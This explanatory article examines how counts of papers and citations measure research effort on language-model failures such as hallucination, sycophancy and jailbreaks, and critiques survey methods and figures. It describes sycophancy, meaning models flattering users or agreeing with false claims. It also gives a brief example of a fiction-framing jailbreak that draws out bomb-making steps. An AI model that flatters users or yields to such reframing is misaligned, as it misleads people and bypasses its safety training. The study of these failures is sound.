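# Paper and citation counts as measures of research effort on AI failures

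## What does it mean to measure research effort on an AI failure?

Research effort on an AI failure is the researcher time, money and computing power spent on understanding or reducing one recurring kind of misbehaviour in AI systems. Nobody records this effort directly, so researchers usually estimate it by counting the scientific papers on the failure or the citations those papers receive. This practice is part of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications.

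A failure class is a recurring kind of misbehaviour that researchers treat as one problem. Hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaks are among the best known, and all occur in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A hallucination, which some researchers call a fabrication, is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing court cases that a model had invented and that they believed were real. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include fluency in the definition. The text is grammatical and reads well, so the wording doesn't reveal the error.

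Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees and praises the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the behaviour in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced it partly to the human ratings that developers train models on, since people more often prefer a response that matches their own views. Researchers define the term differently, which affects any count of papers about it.

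A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training is meant to prevent. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions, but supplies them when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a character explains the steps. The request for the scene is the jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks, formalises this as a transformation of a harmful prompt into a disguised one. The attack counts as successful if the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt, which is used as the standard because the disguised version may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

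People usually ask how much research effort a failure has received because the failure has persisted. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art systems. A failure like that might be neglected, meaning that little effort has gone into it, or intractable, meaning that the effort has produced little progress. Funders have a reason to pay for more of the same work if they suspect neglect, and to look for a different approach if they suspect intractability.

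Some arguments that these failures are hard to fix don't depend on how many people have studied them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because the dominant benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that the remedy is to change how those benchmarks score answers rather than to add more hallucination tests. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the internal components behind a model's deference to a user's false belief also help it revise answers when it gets new information, so suppressing the deference risks damaging the ability to revise. Neither argument establishes how much effort these problems have received, and without some estimate of that, neglect remains possible.

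### Effort, papers and outcomes

Research effort is an input, papers are an output, and an outcome is a change in the failure itself, such as a model inventing fewer court cases. The three are only loosely related. A team can spend a year and a large computing budget on a method that does not work and publish nothing. Another team can publish a method that no developer ever adopts, and a developer can reduce a failure in its product without writing a paper. A paper count therefore measures research attention, meaning visible interest in a problem, and inferring effort from it requires further assumptions.

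People count papers because papers are public, dated and easy to search. arXiv, the main server for computer-science preprints, publishes downloadable monthly submission counts going back to August 1991 on its *Monthly Submissions* page, and the total stood at 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026. For *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent run about 1,100 count queries on arXiv and fetch some 12,000 paper records, which took about 80 minutes. There is no comparable public record of researcher hours or computing budgets.

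A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review. arXiv holds nearly 3 million of them and takes in roughly 24,000 a month, according to Physics Today. The ACL Anthology, the free online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, holds the papers from the main conferences on language processing.

OpenAlex is an open database of papers, authors and the citations between them. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew 101.6 million citations from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, a similar database. Scopus is a commercial citation index that the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004. The choice among these sources matters for AI because much of the work appears as preprints and conference papers, which an index of journals would miss.

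### From papers flagged to effort

A search for papers on a failure class returns a number of hits. Five factors connect that number to effort:

**papers flagged = effort × papers per unit of effort × share published × recall ÷ precision**

- *Effort* is the quantity of interest, here in researcher-years (one person's full-time work for a year).
- *Papers per unit of effort* is how many papers a researcher-year yields, whether or not anyone outside sees them.
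- *Share published* is the fraction of those papers that reach the corpus, the set of papers from which the count comes.
- *Recall* is the share of all on-topic papers in the corpus that the search finds.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged papers that really are on topic.

Precision and recall can be used to correct the raw count. If a search flags 1,000 papers with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, then 800 of them are about the failure. Those 800 are half of the relevant papers in the corpus, so the true number is 1,600. The raw count was too low by more than a third, even though a fifth of the flagged papers were irrelevant.

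A paper count can double while research effort stays the same. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years yield two papers each, and 80% of those papers reach the corpus, which then holds 1,600. The search finds half of them and adds 200 false hits, so it flags 1,000 papers in total. If better writing tools let each researcher-year yield four papers instead, the corpus holds 3,200 papers and, at the same rates, the search flags 2,000.

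Doubling the effort would also have produced a count of 2,000, as would raising the search's recall from 0.5 to 1. If authors published everything they wrote, the count would rise to 1,250. An increase in any of the first four factors therefore looks like more effort to someone who sees only the total. Lower precision also raises the count, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 would bring it to 2,000.

The relation is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, but it helps check what a given comparison assumes. If recall is equally poor every year, the counts still show the trend correctly even though their level is wrong. Comparing hallucination with sycophancy requires more assumptions, because recall, precision and the other factors would have to be about equal for both.

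### How steady the factors are

How many relevant papers a keyword search finds depends on the terms researchers use, and those terms change. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 versions of one preprint. A search for "sycophancy" could find the August version but miss the October one.

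Researchers who count papers try to find most of the relevant ones (recall) without including many irrelevant ones (precision) by searching in two stages. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers read the main surveys in both fields, drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to screen every paper that matched at least one. That left 6,442 papers. The long keyword list is meant to improve recall and the model to improve precision, but the model cannot recover a paper that the keywords missed. Recall is also harder to check. Reading a sample of the hits shows how many are wrong, but estimating how many relevant papers were missed requires reading ones that the search rejected.

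The share of research that gets published depends on archives' rules as well as authors' choices. 404 Media reported that arXiv had begun to restrict review articles and position papers in computer science after a flood of AI-generated submissions. arXiv said it was enforcing old rules more strictly. A survey of hallucination research is a review article, so a count based on arXiv could fall even if the amount of research stayed the same. The share is also lower because some companies keep research internal.

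Papers per unit of effort is the factor with the most recent evidence, and the evidence is mixed. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, use a simpler identity of the same kind, in which the number of papers equals the number of authors times the average papers per author, with each paper's credit split among its authors. They find that growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the growth in arXiv's computer-science papers from 2022 to 2025. This seems to support using paper counts as a measure of effort, since it suggests that more papers mean more people.

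The average number of papers per author barely changed between 2021 and 2025, because many new authors, who averaged only 0.33 papers a year, offset a rise among continuing authors. Those who published in both years went from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year, a gain of 41%. Roughly three-quarters of the people who first posted computer-science papers on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so part of the growth in authors comes from established researchers starting to use arXiv. Author counts also don't measure effort, since someone who spent a weekend on a paper counts the same as someone who spent a year on it.

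Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of AI writing tools on individual output. They ran a detector over abstracts, dated each author's adoption of language models to the first flagged paper, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more arXiv papers per author. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) objected to the dating rule in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. An author who submits several papers in a month has more chances of being flagged that month, so the first flag tends to fall in a busy month that follows quieter ones. In their simulation, this alone produced an apparent rise in output even though the tools had no effect.

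Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the artefact is real and re-estimated the association in ways that avoid it. One test identified adopters from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. That design has no control group, and a more conservative one gave a lower bound of about 7%. The association looks fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. In any case, 36.2% would be a poor value to use in the relation above for hallucination papers, because the original study left out the core AI fields and its data stop in June 2024.

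The tools have changed a good deal since then. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says the old "practical limit" on how many papers one person can submit is now in doubt. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Contaldi dates a sharp break in growth to the turn of 2025–2026, just after the release of AI models that can work for long stretches unsupervised. His own paper took about 3.75 hours from first question to full draft, and he guesses it would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

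The break is strongest in mathematics, however. Contaldi finds no sign of it in arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence and for computation and language, where much of the work on language-model failures appears. Those categories had been growing by more than 40% a year. Submission counts cannot show how much of that growth came from extra effort and how much from papers taking less work to produce.

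### Shares, split credit and the limits of indicators

Many studies report a share instead of a count, so their results depend on the denominator, the total they divide by. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, identified 14,648 relevant papers in a corpus of 250,000, or just under 6%. By 2025, the same kind of work made up more than 30% of language-model papers. Both figures are correct, but either could mislead readers about the size of the field if quoted without its denominator. The mix of papers in the denominator also matters. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and 76.5% of them come from machine-learning venues, so any overall share from that corpus mostly describes machine learning.

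Measuring who does the research also requires dividing credit for each paper. Fractional counting splits a paper among institutions in proportion to their authors. A paper with three authors at a university and one at a company adds 0.75 to the university's count and 0.25 to the company's. If each got credit for the whole paper, the institutions' totals would add up to more than the number of papers. Li and colleagues apply the same rule to individual authors.

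The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, is the best-known statement by specialists in research measurement on the limits of such numbers. Its eighth principle warns against "misplaced concreteness and false precision" and calls for several indicators instead of one, with error bars where the uncertainty can be quantified. In the worked example above, a recall between 0.4 and 0.6 would put the true number of papers between about 1,330 and 2,000, and a report that gave only "1,600" would hide that range.

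The ninth principle concerns how people change their behavior once they know they are being measured. In the 1990s Australia funded university research by a formula based largely on the number of papers, and by 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about Aus$800 to the university. Under this formula, Australian researchers published more papers, but in less-cited journals.

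## Which limitations of language models get the most papers?

*LLLMs*, the survey of about 250,000 papers mentioned above, compares many failure classes within one corpus, so their shares are calculated from the same totals. The survey, by Aida Kostikova of Bielefeld University and five colleagues, concludes that reasoning is the most studied limitation of language models, followed by generalization (coping with tasks or inputs unlike the training data), hallucination, bias and security. Reasoning leads clearly at the main language-processing conferences, but on arXiv the order depends on how one groups the papers.

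"Limitation" is a wider term than "failure class". It also covers, for example, the cost of running a model and its difficulty with long documents.

### From 245,835 papers to 14,648

The team collected 227,257 arXiv papers and 18,578 "ACL" papers from January 2022 to March 2025. The arXiv papers came from four categories: computation and language, machine learning, artificial intelligence, and computer vision. "ACL" is the team's shorthand for the leading venues in the ACL Anthology plus ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Some arXiv papers later appear at an ACL venue, and the team kept them in the arXiv set, so the combined totals count some work twice.

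The choice of arXiv categories affects the counts for some failures more than others. Cryptography and security was not among the four categories used, so a paper filed there entered the corpus only if it was also listed under one of the four. Of the limitation papers that entered this way, 57.7% dealt with security risks, so the corpus probably misses a good deal of work on jailbreaks.

The team then filtered the papers by keyword. To choose the keywords, they started with 50 papers about language models and 50 about other things, ran a program that extracts keywords from abstracts, and kept the words that were much more common in the first group. They then added 100 papers to each group and repeated the process until they had used all the papers. This produced 90 terms, such as "LLM", "GPT" and "chain of thought prompting". Of the 245,835 papers, 64,110 (26%) had at least one of these terms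 in the title or abstract.

The published list includes "hallucination" and "jailbreak" but not "sycophancy". A paper could pass the filter just by containing "hallucination", while a paper on sycophancy needed another listed term, such as "language models". Few papers on sycophancy would lack such a term, so this difference probably matters little.

Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta, then rated each remaining paper from 0 to 5 on how much its title and abstract discuss the limitations of language models.

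| Rating | What the abstract contains | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of language models | 12,277 |
| 1 | Language models, but no limitations | 12,430 |
| 2 | A brief mention of a limitation, for example to justify a new method | 24,721 |
| 3 | One or two limitations in moderate detail, but not as the main focus | 7,331 |
| 4 | Limitations as a major focus | 6,758 |
| 5 | Nothing but limitations and challenges | 559 |

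The team counted papers rated 3 or higher as limitation papers, which gave 14,648. A cut-off of 2 would have given 39,369, and a cut-off of 4 would have given 7,317.

The cut-off also excludes some of the work readers might most want to count. One of the team's examples is a 2024 conference paper whose abstract says that models are overconfident about questions with no definite answer, then proposes a training method to improve their responses. Human annotators gave it a 2 because the abstract mentions the limitation only briefly. It therefore falls outside the count, although a paper that only documented overconfidence at length would be included. As a measure of work on reducing failures, 14,648 is likely to be too low.

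### How well the model's ratings match human ratings

To check the model, two professors, a doctoral student and a master's student rated 445 abstracts by hand. The master's student rated 195 of these alone, after three rounds of rating and discussion by the group. The team then compared three language models and chose Llama because its ratings came closest to the human ones.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

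**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The survey includes a table comparing Llama's ratings with the final human ratings, and they match exactly in 62% of cases. Given how often Llama and the humans used each rating, about 24% would match by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.24), or 0.50.

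Plain kappa penalizes a 2 against a 3 as much as a 0 against a 5. The team's main measure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of the gap, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. On that measure, Llama scored 0.74 against the human ratings, and the humans scored 0.75 against each other. The humans' plain kappa was only 0.57. The humans often disagreed with each other, and Llama often disagreed with them, but usually by one point.

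A one-point disagreement affects whether a paper counts only when it is between 2 and 3. In the grid, Llama rated 131 abstracts at 3 or higher, and humans did the same for 91 of them, a precision of 69%. Humans rated 115 abstracts at 3 or higher in total, so recall was 79%. Llama also tends to overrate abstracts. Its rating was higher than the human rating 109 times and lower 65 times.

Applying the correction from the previous section would reduce 14,648 to about 12,900. That figure is still rough because precision could be different in the full set that Llama rated, where 87% of the papers came from arXiv, compared with a third of the hand-rated abstracts. For the ranking of topics, it matters more whether the errors are spread evenly across topics. About three in ten of the papers in the ranking probably don't belong there, and if Llama overrates abstracts about attacks more often than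 abstracts about reasoning, the ranking will overstate the amount of research on security.

Some of the survey's totals disagree with each other:

- The text gives 245,835 collected papers and a table gives 246,799. The table's own entries add up to 245,835, so the text is right.
- The grid of ratings adds up to 458 abstracts instead of 445. The breakdown of the hand-rated sample also lists 82 papers from the 2023 volume of one journal, although only 32 papers from that volume had passed the keyword filter.
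- A table gives 2,387 ACL and 12,261 arXiv limitation papers, which add up to 14,648. The text beside it gives 2,338 and 8,782.

The last gap is the largest. The smaller arXiv count, 8,782, is probably left over from an earlier version of the dataset, because it is consistent with a total of 41,991 arXiv papers that still appears in a figure caption. The 8,782 count is also too low, because one of the two sorting methods assigned topics to more than 10,000 arXiv papers.

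### Two ways of sorting the papers

To find the limitation papers' topics, the team used only the sentences in each abstract that describe a limitation, plus key phrases that another model, GPT-4o, wrote for them. They sorted this material in two ways.

The first method, HDBSCAN with BERTopic, converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for dense groups of similar texts. Each paper goes into at most one group, and about 14% of the arXiv papers fit into none. GPT-4o named the groups from their most typical words.

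The second method, LlooM, also starts by grouping the texts, but then has a language model write a yes-or-no question for each topic. For hallucination on arXiv, the question is whether the text mentions inaccuracies or fabricated content. Llama answers every question for every paper, so a paper can have several topics, and the arXiv papers have 1.8 on average.

Reasoning is the most common topic among ACL papers on limitations, accounting for 36.4% of them under single-label sorting and 26.3% under multi-label sorting. The single-label figure is higher partly because that reasoning group also included papers about combining text with images and about languages other than English.

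On arXiv, single-label sorting puts social bias first with 16.8%, then security with 15.9% and reasoning with 10.9%. Multi-label sorting puts trustworthiness first with 21.0%, then reasoning with 13.2% and generalization with 10.1%. The yearly shares in the survey's supplement make it possible to extend the comparison. In 2024, the order on arXiv was:

| Place | Single-label (HDBSCAN) | Multi-label (LlooM) |
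|---|---|---|
| 1 | Social bias | Trustworthiness |
| 2 | Security | Reasoning |
| 3 | Reasoning | Generalization |
| 4 | Context and memory | Hallucination |
| 5 | Combining text and images | Alignment with human values |
| 6 | Hallucination | Bias and fairness |
| 7 | Conversation | Security |

Bias drops from first place to sixth and security from second to seventh, although the papers are the same.

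Neither first-place ranking is very convincing. The word "bias" covers 93% of the social-bias group in the ACL papers, and the next most typical word is "gender". In the arXiv group of the same name, "bias" covers only 41%, and the next most typical words are "prompt", "variability" and "response". The arXiv group seems to combine research on prejudice with research on models that give different answers when the user rewords a question, although the label makes it look like a single large topic.

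The trustworthiness category is so broad that almost any paper about a model's failures could qualify. A paper counts if the text refers to concerns about the reliability or trustworthiness of a model's outputs. Of the papers in this category, 1,650 also count under reasoning, 1,310 under alignment and 1,117 under security.

The 21.0% is also doubtful, because *LLLMs* elsewhere puts trustworthiness at 40–45% of arXiv limitation papers in each quarter. The 21.0% is most likely a share of all topic labels rather than of papers. With 1.8 labels per paper, it would correspond to about 38% of papers, and the 13.2% for reasoning to about 24%. The order stays the same, but these percentages are not directly comparable with the single-label ones.

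Reasoning is the only topic that ranks in the top three in both corpora under both methods, so the team's conclusion is defensible. But the conclusion depends on treating trustworthiness as a catch-all category and on giving weight to the ACL papers, which make up only 16% of the total.

A topic can also come first in such a count while researchers complain that it is neglected. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls its topic "underexplored as a unified research area" and describes earlier work as case by case. The reasoning groups in *LLLMs* include scattered work of this kind, along with papers on prompting techniques and benchmarks, so a high count doesn't mean anyone has brought the results together. Survey writers also have some incentive to describe their subject as overlooked.

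### How far the two methods agree

The team argues that the main findings are reliable because two very different methods find the same large topics. The topics' names do match, but the papers assigned to each topic match less closely.

The team compared two groups using the Jaccard index, the number of papers in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Two groups of 100 papers that share 50 have an index of 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. On arXiv, the index is 0.57 for security, 0.48 for hallucination, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.29 for bias. If the two groups for each topic were equal in size, the hallucination groups would share about two-thirds of their papers and the reasoning groups would share fewer than half.

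The survey's text overstates how well its methods agree. It reports that reasoning, hallucination, security and bias all match with an index above 0.4 in both corpora, but in its tables reasoning is below 0.4 in both and bias is below 0.4 on arXiv. Across all the papers, the similarity between the methods' groupings is 0.23 for ACL and 0.22 for arXiv, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

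The two methods agree on trends more often for arXiv than for the smaller ACL set. They show the same direction over time for six of the eight arXiv topics that the team could match. For ACL, the team reports agreement on four of six topics in the text, but the table shows only two. The clearest conflict on arXiv is over long documents. Work on this limitation falls significantly as a share of limitation papers under one method and stays flat under the other.

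The team also had two people sort 110 papers by hand, using the topics that each method had produced. For single-label sorting, the people agreed with the method about as well as with each other on the ACL papers (a plain kappa of 0.74 against 0.79), but less well on the arXiv papers (0.55–0.59 against 0.71). Agreement with the multi-label method was also weaker on arXiv than on ACL. The check supports the topics it covered reasonably well. However, the team left out trustworthiness, the largest multi-label topic on arXiv, because it overlapped so much with other topics, so it has no human validation.

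The survey team also notes that both methods can give somewhat different groups when run again, and that using only abstracts may undercount limitations that authors describe in unusual or new terms. The team warns that its trends show how much researchers discuss a limitation, not how severe it is.

### Hallucination and the choice of denominator

Under multi-label sorting, hallucination papers rose from 1.28% of arXiv's language-model papers in 2022 to 4.14% in 2023, an increase of 223%. No other topic on arXiv grew as fast that year. But the increase in hallucination's share of limitation papers between 2022 and early 2025 was not statistically significant.

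The two results are compatible because they use different denominators:

**hallucination papers ÷ language-model papers = (hallucination papers ÷ limitation papers) × (limitation papers ÷ language-model papers)**

Papers on limitations made up a growing share of language-model research. Hallucination's share of all language-model papers could therefore have risen even if its share of limitation papers did not.

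Judging roughly from the yearly figures, more of the 223% increase came from a shift towards hallucination within limitation research than from the general growth of limitation topics. The shares of all 15 multi-label topics add up to 31.0% of language-model papers in 2022 and 46.8% in 2023, counting papers on several topics more than once, so limitation topics as a whole grew by a factor of 1.5. Hallucination grew by a factor of 3.2, so its share of all topic labels roughly doubled, from 4.1% to 8.8%. That share was again 8.8% in 2024.

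The significance test could easily miss this pattern. The team used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of quarters and counts how often the later one is higher. It is designed to detect a steady rise, but hallucination's share jumped once and then levelled off. Its score was 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that the share rose in about 54 of the 78 pairs and fell in about 24. With 13 quarters, that score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Under single-label sorting of the same corpus, the rise was significant, with a score of 0.51 and a p-value of 0.017.

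The "not significant" result is therefore weak evidence that attention to hallucination was stable. The 223% figure is also somewhat uncertain because it starts from a small base. Only 5,726 arXiv papers from 2022 passed the keyword filter, and 1.28% of those is 73 papers.

Single-label sorting gives an even larger increase of 867%, from 0.03% to 0.29%. The survey describes these figures as shares of language-model papers, but they are too small for that and fit the total of all collected papers. They are also rounded to two decimal places, so 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%, and the true increase could be anywhere from about 700% to 1,100%.

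Generalization shows the same effect in reverse. Its share of arXiv limitation papers fell from around 35% in the second quarter of 2022 to about 20%, a statistically significant decline. Its share of all language-model papers hardly changed, at 5.88% in 2022 and 5.83% in 2024. But the number of arXiv papers that passed the keyword filter rose almost fivefold, so the number of papers on generalization must have grown several times over. Work on generalization therefore declined, held steady or grew, depending on the measure. For research effort, the number of papers usually matters most, since a topic's share can fall just because other topics gain researchers faster.

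### Failures without a group of their own

Of hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaks, only hallucination has its own topic in the survey. Jailbreaks fall under security, together with data leaks, hidden triggers planted during training and other attacks. "Jailbreak" is only the eighth most typical word in the arXiv security group, so the 15.9% for security is a poor measure of how much work there is on jailbreaks.

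Sycophancy forms no topic under either method, and the word is not among the typical words of any topic, but researchers may still have been studying it. The single-label method required at least 40 papers to form a group on arXiv and 25 in the ACL set. There may have been too few papers on sycophancy to meet that minimum, or there may have been enough, but the method put them in a broader group because their wording resembled that of other papers. Many papers on sycophancy would also fall under the multi-label questions about alignment and trustworthiness.

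Quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, has its own arXiv group with only about 45 papers, judging by its yearly shares. A small topic could therefore form its own group if its vocabulary was distinctive enough. Up to March 2025, sycophancy either had fewer than about 45 papers or did not stand out clearly from neighbouring topics. We would need to search for sycophancy papers directly to find out which.

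The journal version of *LLLMs* came out in *ACM Computing Surveys* in April 2026, but its data still end in March 2025. Its 2025 figures cover only one quarter, and the team advises caution about any apparent decline in them. The ranking is now 18 months old, and the literature is growing fast.

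## How many papers address hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaks?

No complete count exists of the papers on hallucination, sycophancy or jailbreaks. Published counts of hallucination papers range from 30 to 513, and counts of sycophancy papers from 26 to 70. The largest count of jailbreak papers also includes papers on many other kinds of attack on AI systems.

Most of these numbers come from review articles. A review's survey corpus is the set of papers it collects and classifies. The size of that corpus depends on how much research exists and on what the reviewers wanted to write about.

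### How reviewers assemble a survey corpus

Reviewers usually run search terms through several databases, remove papers that don't meet their inclusion rules, and follow references to find papers that the search missed. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and Google Scholar for phrases such as "LLM hallucination" and "hallucinated text generation", for the years 2020 to 2025. They also checked the reference lists of highly cited articles. Their corpus then shrank as follows:

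| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 157 |
| After reading titles and abstracts | 112 |
| After removing 7 duplicates | 105 |
| After removing 5 because of their language | 100 |
| After removing 58 without an available full text | 42 |
| After checking fit with the review's framework | 30 |

Nearly half of the 127 papers removed were dropped because their full texts were missing, which has nothing to do with whether a paper is about hallucination. The last step depends on the reviewers' interests, since they wanted papers they could sort by stage of a model's development and use. They say they chose representative studies and did not try to list every paper. The count of 30 papers on hallucination is therefore not a valid measure of research attention.

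Surveys also lag behind the field. The review by Lamba and colleagues came out in August 2026 and covers no papers from after 2025. Journal publication can take months even after a review is finished. Alansari and Luqman posted their hallucination survey as a preprint in October 2025, and the journal version appeared in August 2026. If a literature has grown steadily by 40% a year, about the rate at which arXiv's main AI categories had been growing, a fifth of its papers appeared in the last eight months, and a review that stops eight months before publication misses them.

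### Hallucination

The count of 513 comes from *Large Language Model and Hallucinations* (Mustaffa, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which searched paper titles in Scopus as of May 2025. The query began with `large AND language AND model OR "llm" AND hallucinations` and ended with `OR "wrong information" OR "false information" OR "chatgpt"`.

The last search term, "ChatGPT", let in unrelated papers. All of the ten most-cited papers they list have both "large language models" and "ChatGPT" in the title, and none has "hallucination". The first, with 2,313 citations, is about opportunities and challenges in education, and the next two test ChatGPT on the United States medical licensing exam. Scopus therefore seems to have accepted any title that contained "large language model" and at least one of "hallucinations", "wrong information", "false information" and "ChatGPT". If so, the search also missed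 hallucination papers whose titles use "LLM" without spelling it out. Because the search included unrelated papers and missed relevant ones, the true number of hallucination papers could be higher or lower than 513.

The yearly figures have problems too. Mustaffa and colleagues found 145 papers from 2023, 259 from 2024 and 109 from 2025, but they mistakenly report each year's percentage of the 513 papers (28, 50 and 21) as the number that focused on hallucination. They also give three different end dates for their search: December 2023, December 2024 and May 2025. Even with the latest date, the 2025 count covers at most five months, which is a rate of at least 262 papers a year. That is slightly more than in 2024, so the lower count is not evidence of the shift in research priorities that they suggest might explain it.

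Reviewers who read the papers they collect arrive at smaller numbers. Kazlaris, Antoniou and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Insight*, reviewed ways of reducing hallucination, with a cut-off of 12 August 2025. They started with 412 records, found 329 eligible, and used 221 to classify the methods, although in their abstract they describe the classification as covering "over 300 studies". Their query as printed would match every paper containing the word "evaluation", far more than 412, so they must have narrowed the results in some other way.

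*A Systematic Literature Review of Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Woesle, Fischer-Brandies and Buettner, 2025) covers 125 papers published between 2015 and January 2025. It includes only peer-reviewed work from IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and ScienceDirect, so it excludes preprints and the ACL Anthology.

Excluding preprints could greatly reduce the number of papers counted. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) covers only hallucinations in computer code, such as calls to functions that don't exist. It includes 5 papers from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 13 from the first half of 2025. A count limited to peer-reviewed work would have left out the 54% that are arXiv preprints.

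The totals therefore differ mainly because the reviewers counted different things: titles in an index, methods for reducing hallucination, peer-reviewed papers, or examples for a framework. The dates they covered matter less, since the review with the latest coverage, by Lamba and colleagues, has the smallest corpus.

All four general counts fall far short of the likely size of the literature. The multi-label results from *LLLMs* imply roughly 1,900 arXiv papers on hallucination between January 2022 and March 2025 (12,261 limitation papers × 1.8 topic labels per paper × 8.8% of labels). This estimate is rough and probably too high, because the classifier used a broad definition of hallucination. Even half that number would be more than four times the size of the corpus of Kazlaris and colleagues.

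### Sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers from 2023 to 2026. Its bibliography lists more than 60 papers with a form of the word "sycophancy" in the title. Only nine of them date from before 2025, which helps explain why *LLLMs*, whose data end in March 2025, has no topic for sycophancy. Some of the later papers may have circulated earlier as preprints.

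The team searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and OSF, an open repository for research, and added papers that they knew of or that other researchers recommended. To be included, a paper had to use the word "sycophancy" for a model's behaviour and to define it, measure it or give clear examples. The team wanted to cover every kind of behaviour that researchers call sycophancy, but they say that the review is not exhaustive, so their count of 70 is best read as a minimum.

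Zhou, Littlejohn and Garrard (2026) searched more narrowly and found far fewer papers. Their article in an undergraduate research journal, *A Scoping Review of Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, analysed 26 papers from arXiv, the ACL Anthology and Scopus.

#### One word for several behaviours

Ye and colleagues sorted their papers in two ways. They asked whether the model defers to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or through tone, framing and omission. Two of them classified each paper independently and agreed 88.3% of the time. A paper could count in more than one cell:

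| | Checkable claims | Opinions and preferences | User's traits | User's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The cells add up to 130 entries, 101 of which concern the user's positions. Only one paper deals with implicit deference to the user's traits, such as a model lowering its standards because it assumes the user isn't very capable. A funder who knew only that there were 70 papers on sycophancy would not know that barely any covered this form.

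The definitions vary just as much. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured agreement with false claims, approval of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they framed a request for advice. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes a typology that includes emotional alignment with the user, which it says existing classifications overlook. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating a model's responses, has three components, and people see one of them, excitement, as positive. A paper on making a chatbot less enthusiastic might therefore count as work on sycophancy without addressing anything that users dislike.

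These differences affect results. Ye and colleagues compare two benchmarks. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when the user disputes a factual answer, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model validates users who ask for personal advice.

False agreement and excessive praise also appear to be separate behaviours inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared a model's internal activity when it did and didn't show a behaviour, and took the average difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims but hardly changed how often it gave praise. Adding the direction for praise had little effect on agreement. The main tests used simple arithmetic and factual questions, so the separation might be less clean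 in ordinary conversation, although the paper reports that it also holds on a benchmark of longer, unscripted exchanges. If the separation does hold in ordinary conversation, a method that reduces false agreement may not reduce excessive praise, and adding up the papers on both overstates the effort on either.

#### What the experts disagree about

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, including 47 who had written a paper covered by the review. Nearly all respondents (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed considerably when each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

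The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the behaviours. For a single expert it was 0.184, so more than 80% of the variation came from the experts' own standards and from noise. For the average of all 106 experts it was 0.96, because individual disagreements largely cancel out:

**(106 × 0.184) ÷ (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.96**

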